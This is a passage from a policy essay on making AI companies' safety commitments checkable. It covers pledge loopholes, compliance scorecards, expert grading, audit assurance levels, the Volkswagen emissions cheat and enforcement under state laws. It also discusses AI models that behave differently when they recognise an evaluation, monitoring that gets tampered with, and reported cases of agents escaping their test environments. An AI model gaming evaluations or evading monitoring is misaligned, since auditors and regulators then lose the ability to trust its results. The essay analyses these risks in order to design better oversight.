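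The draft tries to prevent this by requiring the company to *show* that the rise is below 5 points, so uncertainty counts against the company. But even if the new model were no better, Larkfield would need about 1,000 tasks per model for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that any rise was below 5 points. OpenAI's most realistic hacking test for GPT-5.3-Codex had only 15 simulated networks. In practice, companies could rarely use the similar-systems exception, and the draft would produce more full reports than its drafters might expect. A larger margin would make the exception easier to use, but would also let more real improvements qualify for it.

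Companies could also avoid the commitment through a joint venture. Larkfield and its rival Moorgate could each own half of a new company, give it their researchers, and claim that it is an affiliate of neither. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this problem by forbidding countries to help anyone do what they may not do themselves. A similar sentence would improve the draft, although it might also cover Larkfield's sales of computing power to a university. Without it, the anti-circumvention clause would probably stop a venture that existed mainly to avoid reporting, but one with a sound business reason would be harder to challenge. McBarnet found that after judges remarked that one tax scheme had no business purpose and was over by lunchtime, advisers gave later schemes a purpose, recorded it in the minutes, and spread the steps over a longer period.

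The draft's largest remaining gap is that it barely addresses the quality of the report. A company could run just one easy test in each area and publish the results on time. Specifying the tests would help for a few months, until models became too capable for those tests to be useful.

### Signatures, small trials and fairness

Companies may refuse to sign anything this strict, in which case a weaker pledge might protect more people. Suppose 20 companies would sign a loose pledge that covers 30% of their important releases, and ten would sign a strict one that covers 90%. If all the companies have the same number of important releases, the strict pledge covers 50% more of them. But the companies that most need the strict pledge may not sign it, since careless developers have the most to lose by signing.

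A British pledge on tax gives some reason for optimism. In 2009 the government asked banks to sign a voluntary code promising not to seek tax results contrary to what Parliament intended. At first none agreed, according to a Guardian column quoted in Tax Research UK's *The need for a change in jurisprudence* (2009), and banks' lawyers cited a 1936 judgment that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax. Most banks had adopted the code by early 2013. HMRC's *Banking Manual* explains that refusing still had no obvious downside, so Parliament required a yearly report listing the banks that have signed, in which HMRC may also name any that break the code. By March 2025, 314 banks had signed and six had not, according to HMRC's *The Code of Practice on Taxation for Banks* (2025).

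The code seems to have changed some behaviour. Tax Journal's *Code of practice on taxation for banks* (2019) reports that HMRC's interventions under the code prevented about £170 million in tax losses in 2017–18. In the year to March 2025, HMRC found no breaches, and no bank asked it about a doubtful transaction before going ahead. HMRC attributes the lack of questions partly to better understanding and changing attitudes, but it is judging its own programme, and other rules against avoidance became stricter over the same period. Banks also have to deal with HMRC whether they sign or not, which gives it more influence over them than any government body yet has over most AI developers. The main lesson is that publishing the names of those that refuse can make it easier to get others to sign a broad promise.

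Strict duties might also discourage staged release. The draft's testing exception keeps small trials easy, since Larkfield would only have to publish a short notice. Companies will keep their trials just below the limit of 1,000 testers, much as Japanese carmakers designed cars around the thresholds in Japan's fuel rules, but this would do little harm because a trial with 999 people is still small. The 60-day limit is a bigger worry, because a company might find a serious fault on day 55. The panel should probably be able to grant one extension, so that the company has time to investigate without stopping the trial or rushing out a report.

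Vague clauses raise a more basic question of fairness, because people can't obey a rule if they learn what it means only after breaking it. When Britain's tax anti-abuse rule was new, Phillips and Stewart (2013) complained in *Examining HMRC's GAAR guidance* that the meaning of "abusive" remained unclear for anyone whose affairs didn't match the official examples. *General Anti-Avoidance Rules as Regulatory Rules of the Fiscal System*, a chapter on New Zealand's version, recounts an argument that such clauses breach the rule of law, but that the nature of tax law and a well-funded avoidance industry justify the breach. That justification is weaker for AI, because nobody yet sells schemes for getting round safety pledges.

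The draft borrows the British test, so a company does not breach the commitment if reasonable people could defend what it did. It could also borrow the rules that HMRC must prove abuse and that a practice HMRC has previously accepted counts as evidence in the taxpayer's favour. Publishing the panel's reasons would help companies predict its decisions and compare their treatment with their rivals'. McBarnet warns that more published decisions would also give lawyers more material to work with, but telling companies what the panel expects seems worth that risk.

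A vague clause is easier to justify when the consequences of breaching it are mild. HMRC says a transaction can fall within the voluntary banking code even if it isn't "abusive" under the statute. This broader standard is tolerable partly because the worst a bank faces under the code is publicity. An AI company that put the anti-circumvention clause in its binding framework under California's SB 53 would risk more, so its lawyers would probably advise it to keep the clause in its voluntary policy.

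## How outsiders can check compliance

Suppose Larkfield promises "strict monitoring", switches on a system that checks one conversation in 10,000, and announces that it has kept its promise. An outsider could ask three questions. The first is about the company's conduct, and asks whether the system is running. The second is about its interpretation of the promise, and asks whether anyone could fairly call this monitoring strict. The third is about the worth of the promise itself, and asks whether even strict monitoring would stop a determined attacker. Server logs would answer only the first question.

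| Method | Conduct: did the company do what the text requires? | Interpretation: is its reading reasonable? | Worth: does following the text help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scorecard against a pledge's wording | Partly, from published evidence | No, the scorers apply their own reading | No |
| Grades from a panel of experts | Partly | Rarely | Yes, in the experts' opinion |
| Case-by-case tracker | Yes, if the facts are public | Yes | Sometimes |
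| Audit | Yes, as far as access allows | Only if the auditor may judge it | Only with a standard from outside the company |
| Court case | Yes, because officials can demand documents | Yes | Rarely |
| Independent measurement of results | Indirectly | No | Yes |

### A scorecard for the White House commitments

The most detailed attempt to score companies on the 2023 White House commitments covers the 15 that signed that year and Apple, which joined in July 2024. Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as "Insider threat detection program". They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points (83.3%), and Apple lowest, with 13.3%. The average was 53.3%.

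Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% for this commitment in their abstract, with 11 companies at zero, but 22.9% in their results section. Palantir's score accounts for the whole gap, because the paper's introduction lists the company among those that scored zero while a chart shows it with full marks. Either way, most companies had published almost nothing specific about how they guard their weights.

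Wang and colleagues' rubric avoids the dispute over which models the commitments cover by scoring only each company's flagship model. They chose flagships because the September 2023 text refers to a company's "most advanced model" and the July text names several flagships. This is a sensible way to compare 16 companies, but a company loses no points for releasing a lesser model without a report, so a case like GPT-4.1 wouldn't have affected OpenAI's score.

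Scoring was also difficult when a commitment didn't fit a company's business. A company with no audio or image models automatically got all four points for marking AI-made media. Inflection scored 11 out of 30 (37%) with those points and would have scored 7 out of 26 (27%) without that commitment. But companies that mostly don't build models still got zero for failing to describe how they protect weights. The overall scores therefore partly reflect how well the commitments fitted each business, and Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring future pledges to a company's role.

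Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of 480, or 75.6%, before the team settled the rest by discussion. That is less impressive than it sounds. If both had given points at random at roughly the final rate, they would have agreed about half the time (0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50). Their real agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect:

*(0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51*

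The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording. A company can hardly be sure that it "empowers" its safety team if two careful people with the same documents can't agree on whether it does.

### What public evidence leaves out

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. Only the commitment on public reports required the companies to publish anything. Suppose 80% of companies guard their weights properly but only 30% of those describe how. A scorecard based on publications would give an average of 24%, close to the study's actual result, even though most of the companies had kept their word. Companies also have a decent reason not to describe their defences in detail, since doing so could help a thief.

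Small differences in wording can decide whether a company gets a point. Anthropic got no credit for limiting access to model weights because its policy described access controls in general and didn't mention weights. Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps regardless of contradictory behaviour, which made the scoring more consistent but also more generous. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

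Publications can also make a company look better than it is. California's lawsuit against OpenAI contains a striking allegation about this. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, an outsider who relied on OpenAI's publications would have missed about two-thirds of them. (The two counts may use different definitions of an incident, which OpenAI could raise in its defence.)

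High scores may also reflect a habit of publishing. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Part of the gap comes from the rubric, because Wang and colleagues accepted membership as evidence for two of the indicators on sharing information, but those two points out of 30 explain less than a quarter of it. The forum's members are mostly large companies with the staff to write documents for publication. They may also take more precautions, and the study can't separate these explanations.

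### Expert grades and case files

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) addresses the broader question of whether a company's safety practices are good enough by an absolute standard. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas the experts knew best. In July 2026, Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI failed.

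Grading by experts can catch problems that a scorecard tied to a pledge's wording will miss. Reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause, even where the companies had followed their current texts. But outsiders can't reproduce the grades. The Future of Life Institute let each expert decide how much weight to give each indicator and kept individual grades confidential. It then gave its six subject areas equal weight, although they contain different numbers of indicators. If the experts weighted indicators evenly within each area, one of the four about safety frameworks would count two and a half times as much as one of the ten about sharing information.

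Some of the indicators also measure agreement with the institute. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement it organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject that policy and still keep every promise it had made. The index is therefore more useful as informed opinion about which companies are careful than as a measure of compliance. The institute also acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

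The Midas Project's tracker, Watchtower, works case by case. Its staff compare a release with the policy they believe applied, ask the company for an explanation, and publish their analysis. This can expose a questionable interpretation that a yearly score would hide, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think. Of the three projects, only Watchtower regularly examines whether a company's reading of a policy is reasonable.

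A collection of suspected violations can't show how often companies comply. Four suspected violations in ten releases would be alarming, but four in 200 would be much less so. The Midas Project's tracker looks for failures, so it will contain few promises that companies quietly kept. The project's staff also sometimes have to infer private facts, such as which model Deep Think was running on, from the timing of a launch.

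### Responsible Care and the pollution figures

The chemical industry is an example of what researchers can learn when they can measure results independently. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and badly damaged the industry's reputation. In 1988 the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, which required its members to adopt codes on pollution, accident prevention and relations with nearby communities. Members reported their own progress, and those that fell short faced no real penalty.

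Federal law separately required plants to report their toxic emissions to a public register every year. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used this register to compare members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. It weighted emissions by toxicity and accounted for each plant's size and line of business. Companies with higher emissions were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

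That comparison is not conclusive, because a company that joins with a serious pollution problem may find it harder to improve, regardless of what it promises. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so a member plant was three to four years behind where it would otherwise have been.

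Any such correction depends on assumptions, so I trust the exact figure less than the fact that two different studies found no improvement. A plausible explanation is that members shared the programme's good reputation whether or not they did the work. Joining may also have eased some of the pressure from neighbours and officials to clean up.

The association decided in 2002 to require certification by outside auditors, and members phased it in over the next few years. Both studies use data from before then, so they are evidence against unverified self-reporting but don't show whether certification works. The certifiers mainly examine a company's management system, including its goals, training, records and procedures for correcting faults. A plant could have an excellent system on paper and still release a lot of toxic chemicals. Similarly, checking that an AI company has a safety committee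 and a release checklist wouldn't show whether the models it releases are safe.

AI has nothing like the toxic emissions register. The incident reports that state laws require come closest, but the worst harms are rare, so outsiders can learn little about a company's precautions from a year without one. A better substitute would be a yearly count of smaller failures, such as agents leaving their test environments, under a definition that companies don't write themselves. The alleged difference between OpenAI's 80 incidents and 27 shows why the definition matters.

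### Four levels of audit

An auditor with access to private information can check much more than a scorecard covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much to trust an audit. The lead author works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. The costs are rough guesses from January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor might conclude | What could still escape notice |
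| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Answers from several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Standard tests found no sign of a dangerous ability | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the system's inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, and staff from several departments | The company's tests give the results it reported, and staff followed the release rules for this model | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs |
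| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, plus any process or decision the auditor chooses | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, computer hardware and sites, with surprise inspections | The company is complying, even if it has been trying to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

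Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as an early goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 would become practical during 2026 and that the two highest levels might follow in 2027 if investment began quickly. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since a $1 million audit costs 0.005% of sales for a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue. Companies may worry more about letting outsiders see their models and security arrangements, so the proposal includes secure rooms, monitored laptops and penalties for leaks.

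The two lower levels differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's word. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. If Larkfield provided a document describing its monitoring, the auditor could notice that it lacked detail but probably couldn't find out whether anyone had switched the system on. At AAL-2, the auditor could look at logs, interview the engineers and check that the tested model was the one customers were using.

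Even an AAL-2 audit examines only samples. Suppose Larkfield ran 200 safety tests and misreported ten of them. An auditor who repeats 20 tests at random has about a 66% chance of including at least one of the misreported ones. If Larkfield misreported only one test, perhaps the one that would have stopped the launch, the chance falls to 10%. A good auditor would concentrate on the tests that mattered most to the launch decision, but would need the freedom to choose them.

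Audits, like commitments, can be too narrow in scope. Brundage and colleagues warn about "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's safest product and readers take the result to cover the whole company. A developer may also have internal research models, previews for partners and versions with weaker safeguards, any of which could be more dangerous than the public model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the company as a whole and report what they left out and why. The White House accord requires an auditor by the end of December 2026 but sets no minimum level or scope for the audit.

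The auditor's independence matters as much as access. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a more lenient one next year, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Good experimental evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, report that under this system, auditors often recorded emissions as just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less.

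Brundage and colleagues want AI auditing to move away from direct payment too, and suggest a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for accountants after the energy company Enron collapsed. Strict independence is difficult because experts are scarce and many people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that build them. The proposal would therefore bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs.

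### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A thorough test by an honest tester can still give the wrong answer if the product behaves differently during the test. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements of three diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. The council had expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe.

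The researchers put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. A Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test in a California laboratory.

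The official test followed a fixed, published pattern of speeds on rollers. Volkswagen had written software that recognised the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves in a laboratory. The software turned the pollution controls up for the test and down on the road. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled cars in the United States to update their software, but regulators found that emissions remained too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators threatened not to approve its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

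The road tests cost less than $100,000 and revealed what years of official testing had missed. The researchers needed only a car that any customer could get, their own instrument and a comparison between the laboratory and the road, without access to Volkswagen's code. Regulators then had to take over, because a university had no power to make Volkswagen explain the difference.

An AI model can behave differently when it recognises a test, even if its developer didn't intend this, because it may have learned during training that certain kinds of question come from evaluators. A company can also add stronger filters to the version it gives the auditor, or train a model on questions from a known test. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors keep their questions private, plant identifiable data that would reveal whether a company has trained on them, and confirm that the version they examined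 matches the one on sale. Auditors could also buy ordinary accounts under other names and compare the answers with those from the version they were given.

That last method works only for models that outsiders can use, which excludes companies' internal models. Even with public models, a researcher who tries to defeat the safeguards may break the terms of service and lose access. Wang and colleagues found that companies scored an average of only 34.4% on their promise to reward people who report flaws. They also cite earlier research that found unclear company policies discourage such work. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for researchers who follow accepted practices, which would make independent testing of public models much easier.

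### Who writes the standard

Better access and more realistic tests don't help if the auditor has to check a company against weak commitments. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework would probably find that it had, because the framework is easy to comply with. Readers might take even an honest, correct finding to mean that Anthropic's models were safe, which the auditor hadn't examined.

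Disputes about interpretation create a similar difficulty. An AAL-2 auditor could have confirmed which safeguards OpenAI had in place for GPT-5.3-Codex, but would have needed authority to interpret the framework before deciding whether they were enough. If the contract had required the auditor to use OpenAI's interpretation, the auditor would have repeated the company's conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues partly address this by asking auditors to judge companies against regulations and industry best practice, as well as the companies' own policies. But they acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on detailed enough criteria for frontier AI. Until such criteria exist, an auditor has to use either the company's standard or a personal one, which the company can dismiss as opinion.

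Financial accounting separates writing standards from checking compliance. In the United States, a non-profit board of experts writes the accounting standards, a federal agency oversees the board, and auditors check whether companies follow the standards. Gallagher proposes something similar for AI. The comparison has limits, because accountants have had centuries to agree on what a debt is, while researchers still disagree about how to measure an AI system's ability to deceive. Independent standards and a well-known auditor also failed to prevent fraud at Enron. But under such a system, an AI company that disliked a standard would at least have to argue against it in public instead of writing an easier one.

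Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a more flexible system called regulatory markets. As Gallagher describes it, the government would set the results it wanted, and licensed private regulators would compete to develop ways of achieving them. A developer might choose a regulator with better tests or lower costs, and the government would supervise the regulators. This system could keep up with the technology better than a statute, since a private regulator can replace an outdated test in weeks.

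An obvious danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. The government could take away its licence, but for catastrophic risks it might have little evidence to go on. Suppose companies under a strict regulator have a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and those under a lax one have a 2% chance. Over five years, the chance that nothing happens is

*0.995⁵ ≈ 97.5% under the strict regulator, and 0.98⁵ ≈ 90.4% under the lax one*

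Five years without a major failure would therefore be almost equally likely under either. The government would have to judge the regulators by their tests and by smaller failures, which would require much of the expertise that the market was supposed to provide.

Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, has argued that California was right not to prescribe detailed standards, because the technology changes too quickly for officials to choose good ones. Gallagher largely agrees that officials shouldn't write the technical rules but objects to leaving the job to the companies. An independent body with technical staff and the power to revise its standards every few months seems the best compromise. Its members would need to understand frontier AI and not depend on the leading developers for their next job.

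### Penalties, whistleblowers and lawsuits

The state laws back some of these checks with penalties. Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for the companies concerned. Gallagher cites a reported revenue rate of nearly $20 billion a year for Anthropic, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. A fine would hurt more if it brought bad publicity or if a court counted many separate violations.

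California's whistleblower protections may be more useful, because employees can see what outsiders can't. SB 53 forbids a developer to punish certain employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the problem.

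This protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. If an ordinary engineer at Larkfield noticed that the monitoring was off, the act might not apply. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report almost any breach of a statute, and would probably protect the engineer if Larkfield's legally binding framework included the monitoring. If the promise was only in a voluntary policy, breaking it wouldn't by itself be illegal, and the engineer would have less protection. Keeping detailed promises in a separate voluntary document therefore also leaves staff less protected if they report that the company broke them.

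Illinois's law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, they will produce much better evidence about its conduct but very little about whether the framework is any good. The requirement may not survive. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing federal audits to replace them.

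California's lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face is the most serious enforcement so far. The state is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, any profits from the alleged violations and, under its unfair-competition law, $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. At that rate, 200 violations proved against both would cost $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation, so a case about promises to the public could become very expensive.

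*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. The complaint about being singled out is relevant to whether the state is being fair, but it doesn't address whether OpenAI's own statements were true. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

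The older unfair-competition law may also be better suited than SB 53 to judging narrow interpretations. SB 53 has a good-faith exemption, but under the older law a statement can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead ordinary members of the public, even if the company didn't intend to deceive. That test is close to asking what people would have expected the promise to cover. A company that sincerely believed its "research preview" wasn't a release could still lose if most people would have thought it was. Companies may respond by making fewer and vaguer promises, which would leave outsiders with less to check.
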